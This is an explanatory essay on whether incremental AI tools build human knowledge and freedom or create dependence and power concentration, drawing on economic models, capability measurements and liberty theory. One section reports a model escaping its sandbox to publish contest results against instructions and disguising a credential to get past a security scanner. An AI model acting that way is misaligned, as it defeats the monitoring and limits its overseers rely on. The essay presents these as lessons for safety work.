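# Do incremental AI tools expand human knowledge and freedom, or deepen dependence and concentrate power?

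## The question and the terms it uses

Incremental AI tools, also called intermediate AI capabilities, are AI systems that improve in steps and do part of a task under human direction. Examples include a program that drafts a contract for a lawyer to correct and one that writes code for a programmer who decides what the software is for. The dispute is over whether, over years, these tools leave people more knowledgeable, capable and free, or weaken their skills and give leverage to whoever controls the systems.

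A hypothetical junior analyst at an investment firm has worked with an AI model since her first week. The model is similar to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 for jobs such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Her reports are better than the ones her predecessors wrote at the same stage, but she cannot write one when the service is down. Her firm rents the model from a single company, which charges by the token, a small unit of text.

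The question involves four separate matters that are easy to confuse: what a person using AI tools can do, what she knows, whether her choices are her own, and who has power over her.

Her ability has two measures. Assisted performance is how well she does the task with the tool, and unassisted performance is how well she does it without. Her knowledge becomes visible mainly when the model is wrong. On a test of finding and using figures in real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It failed at least once on each of the others, more than a third of the total, and somebody has to notice such errors. Whether her choices are her own depends on how she treats the model's suggestions about which risks to mention and which rival firms to compare. If she accepts them out of habit, the opinion in the report isn't really hers,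 even though her name is on it. The provider has power over her access to the tool because it sets the price and the terms, and her employer has power because it decides whether to keep paying.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A user could be skilled, well informed and independent-minded while a supplier still held power over her. She could also own the software outright without understanding anything it produces.

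### Tools, assistance and agents

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) defines a tool as something that improves the ratio of success probability to cost at any given level of effort, a definition that fits her case. In the paper's simplest model, a worker improves a product in rounds. In each round, she spots something worth improving with probability γ, called opportunity judgment. Making the improvement brings a net benefit M, its value minus the cost of her effort. The process ends when she spots nothing more to improve. Its expected value is V = γ(M + V), so V = γM/(1 − γ).

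A tool raises M. V equals M when γ is 0.5 and nine times M when γ is 0.9, so the same tool is worth far more to a person who keeps seeing what is wrong with a draft. Agrawal and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, this person puts in less effort per round and still ends up better off.

That is a good part of the optimistic case, and it rests on an assumption that matters for everything that follows. In this version of the model γ and the worker's skill are the same with and without the tool, and effort is purely a cost. But effort may also be how a junior analyst becomes skilled and learns to see what is wrong. If so, the effort she saves has a price that the equation omits. (Agrawal and colleagues do note that a tool might itself raise γ. It might also lower it.)

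Assistance means that a person directs the work, supplies judgment along the way and can reject the result. Substitution means that the system does the task without human judgment while it runs. Agrawal and colleagues point out that full automation requires someone to specify the judgment in advance. Whether a tool assists or substitutes depends on how much of the work one considers. A model that extracts every figure from a set of accounts substitutes for the analyst on that step but assists her with the report as a whole.

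The word "agent" is confusing because it has two meanings. Engineers use it for a model that takes many steps towards a goal, with access to other software, while philosophers use it for a being that acts with intention. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, disputes the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". She argues that machines lack forethought, intentionality and the ability to reflect on what they do, so AI is a tool and should stay under human control. This report's terms do not depend on whether machines have intentions. An agent in the engineers' sense counts as an incremental tool as long as a person sets its goal, can check what it did and can stop it. It becomes a substitute once nobody can really do those things, even if a person still signs off the output.

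A widely shared measure of what these systems can do is the time horizon, which is defined and tracked in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled professionals on most of its hundred-odd software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success against the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how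 it treated the model's attempts to cheat. The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results where work takes judgment. METR cautions that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can run by itself. It also notes that the tasks are mostly software work, self-contained and automatically scored, so they are cleaner than most jobs, and that the people it timed were as new to the tasks as a new hire would be, so an expert who knows the project would often need less time.

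The numbers are much lower for real work inside companies. OpenAI says its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, as the Russian site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam instead requires 80% success and finds that the models can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the models' favour for ambiguous assignments and faulty software. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks at the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

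These success rates help distinguish assistance from substitution. An agent that fails half the time can't replace a researcher, but it can be very useful to one who can tell its failures from its successes. Assistance can also have a large effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses its own models and found that human researchers were still in control and the models served largely as research assistants. METR nonetheless estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role, so the models may not remain mainly assistants.

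### Three senses of freedom

The analyst is freer in the sense that she has more options. She can value a shipping company this afternoon and a water utility tomorrow. This notion of freedom is wider than the one political philosophers usually defend. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1958) defined negative liberty as the area within which a person can act unobstructed by other people, and he insisted that "mere incapacity to attain a goal is not lack of political freedom". By that standard, a tool that lets her do what she never could increases her ability but not her freedom. But Berlin allowed that people who are too poor to buy bread may call themselves unfree if they believe that other people's arrangements keep them poor, and whether they are right depends on a theory about the causes of poverty. An analyst whose supplier cuts her off from a model that all her competitors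 use is in a similar position.

Autonomy, the capacity to form one's own beliefs and values and to act on them, is closer to what Berlin called positive liberty, the wish to be one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes it as acting in a way that takes control of one's life and realises one's fundamental purposes. Berlin thought the idea was easy to abuse. A ruler can claim to know what is good for a man, then claim that the man's "true" self has already chosen it. The same warning applies to software that gives advice. A model that steers the analyst to the conclusion a wiser analyst would have reached may help her, but she has not reached it herself.

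Non-domination is freedom from anyone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the idea its best-known modern defence in *Republicanism* (1997). The usual example is a slave with a kind master. Nobody interferes with him, but he is still not free, because he can live as he likes only while his master allows it. Berlin had already observed that negative liberty concerns how far control extends, not who holds it, so a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of this liberty.

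The analyst's tool can increase her options while reducing her non-domination. OpenAI set the standard price per token for GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below the previous model's, so a firm can buy a quarter more analysis with the same budget. This gives her more options, and nobody has interfered with her. But the lower price also leads her to do more of her work on the rented model, and OpenAI can raise the price at its own discretion, just as it lowered it.

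How far this amounts to domination depends on how far the supplier's power is unchecked. Anthropic sells a rival model, which limits what the supplier can do to the analyst. A long contract, a regulator or her own ability to write the report by hand would also limit it. If those checks disappear one by one, the supplier's power over her grows even if it continues to treat her well. A reader who cares only about actual interference will see no loss until the terms get worse. Defenders of Pettit's view can reply that the analyst may have to arrange her work around the supplier's wishes long before that.

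### Reliance, dependence and missing skills

Reliance is regular use of something in the expectation that it will work. Dependence is reliance that a person or institution could end only with great difficulty or serious loss. An analyst may depend on an AI tool because she can no longer do the work without it. Even if she is fully skilled, she may depend on it because her employer has set deadlines that only assisted work can meet, or because there is no second supplier.

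Cost of exit is hard to measure. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. These large, hypothetical sacrifices show how much the staff value the agents, but not whether a team that lost them would return to where it stood before it had them or end up worse off. The worry about dependence is mostly that the team would end up worse off.

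A person can get there through deskilling or never-skilling. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person or profession once had. Never-skilling happens when newcomers don't acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. The table uses invented scores out of 100 for the analyst and a senior colleague.

| | Before the tool | Now, with the tool | Now, without it | Now, had she never used it |
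|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior colleague | 70 | 85 | 55 | 70 |
| Junior analyst | 30 | 80 | 40 | 65 |

The senior colleague's unassisted performance has fallen by 15 points, which tests before and after would show. The junior analyst's has risen by 10, so the same tests would show an improvement, even though she is 25 points below the figure in the last column. Nobody can observe that figure directly, so a researcher would have to estimate it from a comparison group of newcomers who learned without the tool.

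Many studies of AI assistance measure only how people perform with the tool. For example, a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to a newer or an older Claude model and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match the older model's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design is sound for comparing two tools, but it cannot measure what the participants could do without either one.

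### Two opposed theses

The stabilising-progress thesis is that gradual, widely used AI tools make each later step of AI progress easier to handle. People meet new abilities a few at a time and find the faults while mistakes still do little harm. They adjust their habits and laws, and use existing tools to check new ones. Without this gradual progress, on this view, the same abilities would arrive all at once, among people with no practice in using them.

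According to the dependence thesis, each step is worth taking for the person who takes it, but it also leaves her a little less able to refuse the next. Skills lapse, newcomers never learn them, the old ways of working become unavailable, and control concentrates among the owners of the systems. The stabilising thesis holds that slow change protects people, but on the dependence thesis it is the reason nobody objects, because things never get visibly worse on any one day.

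AI tools can expand knowledge at one level while deepening dependence at another. An analyst may lose the ability to write a report unaided while her profession produces more accurate reports than ever. Or every analyst may benefit while the profession stops producing people experienced enough to tell when the model is wrong. A society with many competing AI suppliers could cope with either outcome more easily than one that relies on a single supplier.

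Both theses can also be true over different periods. For some years the analyst's firm will employ senior staff who learned the work before the tool existed and who catch its errors. Results from those years would rightly favour the stabilising thesis. After the senior staff retire, the same tool in the same office could give worse results, unless the firm has found another way to train people or the tool no longer makes the errors they used to catch. The theses conflict when they concern the same people over the same years. The disagreement is then about whether people's ability to check the tools, and to do without them, keeps up with their use.

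## The case that gradual AI tools make progress safer

No single writer defends the whole stabilising-progress thesis. It is a reconstruction from the work of people who think gradual AI progress can be an advantage and who disagree about much else, including whether anyone should build AI that matches humans at everything. The thesis needs four premises:

1. Small steps give people time to learn from failures before a more capable system arrives.
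2. AI tools improve people's judgement and help them act together, so they handle later steps better.
3. Developers can get protective abilities ready before the dangerous abilities they answer.
4. People and organisations adopt AI slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

Slow progress would not make anyone safer by itself. A society could have ten quiet years and learn nothing from them.

### Learning from failures while they are small

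AI companies defend the first premise when they argue for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step, watching what goes wrong and applying the lessons to the next release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, it made sense to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its GPT-2 model. The company now regards AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the current system is the best evidence about the next one, and releasing it also gives society time to adjust.

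In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a system must perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential ones. In their example, an owner tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, the owner shuts it down, and nobody trusts the design with consequential decisions.

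This filter catches faults that show up when little is at stake. It can miss faults that appear only when a system runs for longer or has more access, as well as deception, where a model behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that better AI also helps people detect it.

*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, one researcher's reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that continuous progress can still be fast. Progress is continuous if it follows the trend that past data would have suggested, and that trend can be very steep. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, and expects the transformation to begin within a few years. Predicting such a change doesn't make it manageable. The reply also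 points out that some errors would leave nobody alive to learn from them, so the scientific value of an experiment that might cause human extinction is no reason to run it.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that the company would then significantly change its deployment plans. The dispute is over how much evidence of danger that would take. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, complained that the company's account favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that standard, OpenAI would often learn the most useful lessons after the harm had occurred.

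One of OpenAI's own failures tests the argument that gradual tools make progress safer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off environment in which they run, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, then submitted its results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential while it was trying to recover other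 systems' private solutions to a problem. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the credential.

OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that can halt a session. The monitor examines the whole sequence of actions, since each action can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The company judged what they missed to be low in severity, and then restored limited access.

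That is close to what the first premise predicts, since the failures happened during limited, monitored use and led to better safeguards. But OpenAI tested those safeguards itself, on the kind of case that had shaped them. In the following months it disclosed more serious incidents and announced further pauses. A defender of the thesis can say that each pause was another chance to learn, but that defense holds only while safeguards improve at least as fast as failures become more serious.

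The contest entry also shows that, regardless of speed, small steps help most with failures that people can undo. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and a series of later record entries built on its method, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. This hurt nobody, because the method was just a better way to train a small language model. If the model had published something dangerous, closing the submission would not have stopped others from using it either.

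### Tools for judgement and coordination

The second premise is that people can use current AI tools to deal with later ones. Its fullest statement is *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought. The paper describes three groups of AI applications that could reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

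Epistemic applications help people see what is coming and understand it. A forecasting system with a long public record of accuracy could give rival governments a shared expectation of what a new technology will do, which neither side's own experts could provide. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also include automated fact-checking, and they include help with moral and philosophical questions because a society can make a catastrophic moral mistake even when it has its facts right.

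AI coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. Two countries might both prefer a treaty to an arms race but refuse to sign because neither can check the other's compliance without sending inspectors who would learn its secrets. An AI inspector that reports violations and reveals nothing else could remove that obstacle. Automated negotiators could also search many possible deals using confidential information that the parties would never show each other.

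Risk-targeted applications deal with a specific danger. Examples include automated research on AI safety, security software that stops thieves from copying powerful models, and screening that stops malicious customers from ordering the ingredients of a new virus.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants AI to remain a tool, has similar hopes. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, he describes systems that trace a claim from the original data to the conclusion, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests before the supplier's. He doubts that markets will produce such tools on their own.

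Most of this has not happened yet. The tools would also help people perform better while using them, but may leave them no better at the task on their own. A foreign ministry that negotiates well with the help of an AI system could be helpless if the system fails or the other side has a better one.

Forethought raises a more direct objection to its own proposal, that coordination tools could help small cliques gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. The tools are useful because they let people who don't trust each other make a deal and stick to it, and conspirators need that as much as diplomats do. Groups could also use tools for making binding commitments to extort others, by committing themselves irrevocably to a threat. Humanity might even bind itself to choices before it is wise enough to make them.

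Giving everyone the same tools would help with the cliques, because outsiders could organise too. It would help much less with extortion, which gets worse as more people can make credible threats. So the premise holds for only some coordination tools. A treaty inspector that can only report what it finds is probably safer than a system that can enforce whatever its owners have agreed.

### Putting the defence in place first

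Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the third premise its best-known slogan, "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration (Buterin, 2025). "Differential" means speeding up some technologies in preference to others. His examples include air filters and wastewater monitoring, which would make a pandemic easier to contain whoever started it.

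Buterin insists that the defence must not depend on giving more power to a central authority. If attack is easier than defence, he expects either constant danger or a protector who takes charge and never gives up power, which would end non-domination even if the protector were kind. He therefore wants technology that protects people without assuming that the right side is in control.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, describe their programme as a version of defensive acceleration limited to AI and aimed mainly at existential risk. They are more willing than Buterin to work through central institutions. One of their methods is to persuade the leaders of AI companies and governments to reserve computing power for protective research, because computing power matters more as AI does more of the research.

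Their other methods are less political. Developers can collect the data a useful tool needs, such as a record of identified mistakes in decision-making, and write tests that show whether the tool works. They can build scaffolding, the software around a general model that fits it to a particular job. They can also remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as a poor interface or a lack of privacy protection that deters cautious institutions from signing up.

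Markets will produce many valuable tools anyway, so Forethought expects that extra effort might bring the most profitable ones forward by only weeks or months. Tools with less commercial appeal might arrive many months or even years earlier. The gain may not last, because investors can catch up or a better model can make the work obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that even a short-lived gain can be decisive if it comes at the right time.

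Suppose attackers get an easy way of finding flaws in hospital software in month 12. Developers finish a defence in month 14, and hospitals take four months to install it. The defence is working in month 18, so hospitals are exposed for six months. In general, the exposure in months is D + A − T, or zero if that number is negative, where T is the month the threat arrives, D is the month the defence is ready and A is the number of months it takes to adopt.

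| Case | Threat arrives | Defence ready | Adoption time | Defence in use | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Month 12 | Month 14 | 4 months | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Defence built 3 months sooner | Month 12 | Month 11 | 4 months | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Adoption also cut by 3 months | Month 12 | Month 11 | 1 month | Month 12 | None |
| Defence built 3 months sooner, but threat 1 month sooner | Month 11 | Month 11 | 4 months | Month 15 | 4 months |

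Building the defence three months sooner halves the exposure, and also cutting the adoption time by three months removes it. In the second row, the defence exists a month before the threat, yet the hospitals still go three months without protection. Forethought emphasises that a small boost can reverse the order in which two abilities appear. That is not enough if the protective ability goes unused, so the dull work on interfaces and institutional trust is as valuable here as the research.

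The main objection to this premise, shown in the last row of the table, is that work on beneficial applications may speed up AI in general and so bring the dangers sooner too. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that the effect depends on the application. Automated negotiation, for example, is far from the core of AI research. Work on it could speed up advanced AI by adding to the excitement and attracting investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other projects, and they expect the net effect to be very small. Automating one field of research could have a larger effect, because the methods may carry over to other fields. They accept this drawback and weigh it against the benefit of having the application sooner.

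In the example, the project brings the defence forward by three months, so it stops being worthwhile if it also brings the threat forward by three months. Nobody has measured the ratio of these two effects for a real application. Automated safety research might be the application whose success matters most, but its ratio is probably the worst because it has the most in common with research on making AI more capable.

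### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor are the main defenders of the fourth premise. They call AI "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet, not because they think it is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing products, and the slow process by which people change how they work. Only the last transforms an economy, and they expect it to take decades.

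Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to the electrification of factories. Early owners replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor, changed nothing else and gained little. The large gains came some 40 years after the first central power station, once factories had changed their layout, training and management. The two argue that a company can likewise release an AI product to everyone overnight but cannot make people reorganise their work around it. AI use has looked shallow by some measures, though the figures are now old. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

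Organisations also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. In his machine-learning conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) distinguished an agent's accuracy from its reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. His team found that over roughly two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

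Caution sometimes comes too late, after a faulty tool has passed its early tests and reached patients. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why adoption in medicine is slow.

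The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both premises, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. Even if legitimate users are slow to adopt AI, attackers may not be. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, since an attacker can cause harm without going through organisational change. Their case for safety from misuse therefore rests on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began to spread through the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Software companies improved their products and paid people to report flaws, and automated tools that find flaws faster than any human became standard for defenders.

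They admit that this transition was painful and that teenagers brought down major websites before the defences caught up. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now, and that the American government has done little about it. Slow adoption makes these institutions harder to protect, as in the example where hospitals take four months to install a defence. The premise of slow adoption is reassuring about jobs and institutions, but it counts against the thesis wherever safety depends on getting a defence into use.

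The argument also omits military AI, which *AI as Normal Technology* says needs a separate analysis. Yet Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe involving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. An army that fears losing a war may not wait decades to reorganise.

### If AI automates AI research

All four premises assume that the period of intermediate tools lasts long enough to be useful. It might not if AI takes over the research that produces the next AI (recursive self-improvement). Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his original proposal concerned short timelines. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up good technologies will not be enough, and someone must also slow the dangerous ones.

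METR's study of Anthropic is the best outside evidence of how far this has gone. It found that benchmark scores were growing a little less than twice as fast as before, though dangerous abilities may not grow at the same rate as those scores.

Even doubling the speed of research would not eliminate the intermediate period, but it would change what limits safety. Suppose that threats like the one to the hospitals arrive every 12 months, and that each leaves hospitals exposed for six months, two while researchers develop a defence and four while hospitals install it. Hospitals then lack protection half the time. If AI doubles the speed of both attack and defence research, a threat arrives every six months and the defence is ready after one month, but installation still takes four. Hospitals now lack protection for five months out of every six. Defence research has sped up as much as attack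 research, but hospitals are worse off because they install defences no faster than before.

Narayanan grants that his framework applies only until some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, breaks the pattern. He doesn't expect a sudden break, partly because "recursive self-improvement" covers a wide range of possibilities. These run from a model testing many small changes to its own design and keeping those that improve its scores, which he considers little more than an automated search over settings, to AI replacing the creativity of all the world's AI researchers. Current systems are much better at tasks with a checkable answer, so he expects self-improvement to make models faster and more efficient well before it makes them more creative. He calls his explanation for why models lag in creativity a hypothesis that needs testing.

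His other argument is that a laboratory breakthrough would not transform the world at once. A new medicine still needs clinical trials, which can involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. This is persuasive about medicine and most jobs, but less so about cyberattacks, which face no similar delay. The time available to prepare defences could run out while self-improving AI still had little effect on the labour market, even over several years.

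### Whether to stop short of general AI

If the intermediate period is valuable and may be short, an obvious response is to prolong it, as Aguirre proposes. He describes AI systems by their autonomy, generality and capability, and would forbid any system that is high in all three. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is highly capable but narrow, so it remains a tool. For tools with some autonomy, he wants a guarantee that limits what they can do, consisting of a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. For some properties, such as a working off-switch, he hopes developers will eventually supply mathematical proof.

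Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little under his proposal. Biologists with powerful tools could make rapid progress without a data centre full of artificial biologists, though some cures would come later, which he counts as a real loss. He is also cautious about its safety, writing that tool AI is "probably" manageable as long as it stays comparable to the most advanced systems of the time.

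OpenAI sees useful tools as steps on the same gradual path to AGI, and it expects to learn how to build AGI safely by building the systems that come before it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt generally prefer speeding up protective applications to slowing down dangerous ones, because more people will cooperate and nobody needs permission to start. But they also hope coordination tools will help developers agree to go slowly enough to be justifiably confident of safety.

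Buterin favours tools over highly autonomous agents for now, and in the long run hopes for a close union of humans and machines. He would begin with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. For instance, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies signed a single weekly authorisation covering every chip. In the hospital example, delaying the threat by six months would remove the exposure entirely if work on the defence continued during the pause, which is doubtful if the defenders need the same computing power.

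Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a stopping point. They think limits on who may have powerful AI would concentrate it in a few hands and leave society brittle, and would delay its spread by a few months at most because freely downloadable models are close behind the leading ones. But even a few months matter in the hospital example, where delaying the attackers by three months protects the hospitals as much as building the defence three months sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a mild version of this, in which evaluations before release give defenders time to prepare, and object mainly to permanent controls.

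Aguirre's proposed boundary is also hard to maintain in practice. He acknowledges that improving any one of a system's autonomy, generality or capability tends to improve the other two. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox was general-purpose, could work by itself for very long periods and, according to OpenAI, had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. It may or may not cross his boundary, but a series of useful improvements brought it close, and the gradual process included no signal to stop there.

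Aguirre's best argument for stopping anyway is that people who decline to build AGI now can build it later, once they know how to do so safely, and nearly everyone would still share in the benefits. This works only if they can make everyone else wait too. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the necessary controls to become more intrusive as capabilities advance, until governments are deciding which models and research anyone may publish.

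## How AI tools change the way work is done

The stabilising-progress thesis relies on people noticing what AI tools get wrong, and whether enough people do depends partly on which parts of a job the tools take over. Before the junior analyst writes a report, someone chooses a question, such as whether a shipping company could survive a fall in freight rates. She then drafts the report and checks it, and her firm decides whether to buy the company's shares. AI models save the most effort on the drafting, since a model can write 20 pages faster than she can read two. The firm is now short of people who can ask good questions and find mistakes, rather than short of drafts, and someone there must still decide whether to invest.

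These stages overlap. An analyst who copies out a company's debts by hand may notice that all the loans fall due in the same year and make that the subject of her report. If a model compiles the list, she has to think to check the due dates.

### Which skills a tool replaces

The full model of Agrawal and colleagues includes two abilities besides opportunity judgment (γ). Implementation skill (s) determines how much a person's effort achieves. Payoff judgment (α) is the ability to get value from successful work. For example, a doctor who has the right diagnosis still needs to know which treatment to give.

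When a person spots an opportunity, the net benefit of acting on it is

M = p(se; θ)αΔ − c(e; θ)

Here e is her effort, θ is the quality of the tool, p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, Δ is the value of success and c is the cost of effort. A better tool raises p or lowers c, and makes extra effort less worthwhile.

The tool substitutes for implementation skill, so it is worth more to people who have less of that skill. As in the simpler version of the model, it always complements opportunity judgment. Whether it also complements payoff judgment depends on how much it reduces the user's effort. A diagnostic tool, for example, makes a doctor more accurate at any given level of effort but also leads her to try less hard. If accuracy still rises overall, the tool is worth more to doctors who are good at choosing treatments than to those who are bad at it, but if effort drops so much that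 accuracy falls, the reverse is true.

For one convenient choice of p and c, Agrawal and colleagues find that M = α²Δ²s/4 + θ/s, where s is the worker's skill. The tool contributes θ/s, so somebody half as skilled gets twice the benefit. The value of a person's work is M times the number of improvements she can expect to find. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical workers, with α²Δ²/4 set to 1 and θ to 0.2.

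| Worker | Skill (s) | Expected improvements | Value without the tool | Value with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

Ana carries out the work better than Ben, and the tool narrows the gap between them from 0.5 to 0.3. Cleo is no more skilled than Ben but sees four times as many things to improve, and the tool widens the gap between them from 1.5 to 2.7.

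Inequality can therefore follow a U shape. It falls while tools make up for differences in implementation skill, then rises once differences in judgment dominate. This happens only if implementation skill initially varies enough compared with opportunity judgment. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that most studies of AI cover the falling part of the curve, while the longer record of computers increasing inequality shows the rising part. The turning point depends on formulas they chose for their easy algebra, so it doesn't predict when inequality will start to rise.

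They also conclude that better tools should make full automation less attractive, because an automated system's judgment must be specified in advance and better tools make a person's own judgment more valuable. But this assumes that the machine's judgment does not improve. If the model that writes the drafts also gets better at criticising them, firms have a reason to automate the checking too.

### Who gains most

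In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 an email from a fictional boss and several sources of information. Participants had to write a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants could earn up to $18 in supermarket gift cards for doing well, about 15 hours' pay at the Argentine minimum wage.

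Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated, who had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further degree. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) With AI, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large. Both groups improved, the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.834. The chat logs show that the more educated wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work better, which helps explain the remaining gap. Participants kept some of their gains after losing access to the assistant, as the next section discusses.

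Several studies inside companies have had similar results. In one cited by Cruces and colleagues, 5,172 customer-support agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average with an AI assistant. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained little.

But in a field experiment in Kenya, which Cruces and colleagues also cite, AI business advice had no significant average effect on entrepreneurs' revenues and profits. It helped those who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. Experienced programmers also seem to gain more from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers. The less experienced developers used AI most, but the experienced ones got the productivity gains. That analysis was observational,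 so unlike the Kenyan experiment, it cannot rule out other differences between the two groups as the cause.

The kind of help each assistant gave probably explains much of the contrast. In Argentina, the boss had already chosen the problem, the documents contained all the relevant information, and the assistant could write the work that was graded. In Kenya, a shopkeeper who received a list of suggestions still had to decide which ones suited her shop, carry them out and live with the results. In the model's terms, the Argentine assistant mostly replaced implementation skill, while using the Kenyan one required payoff judgment.

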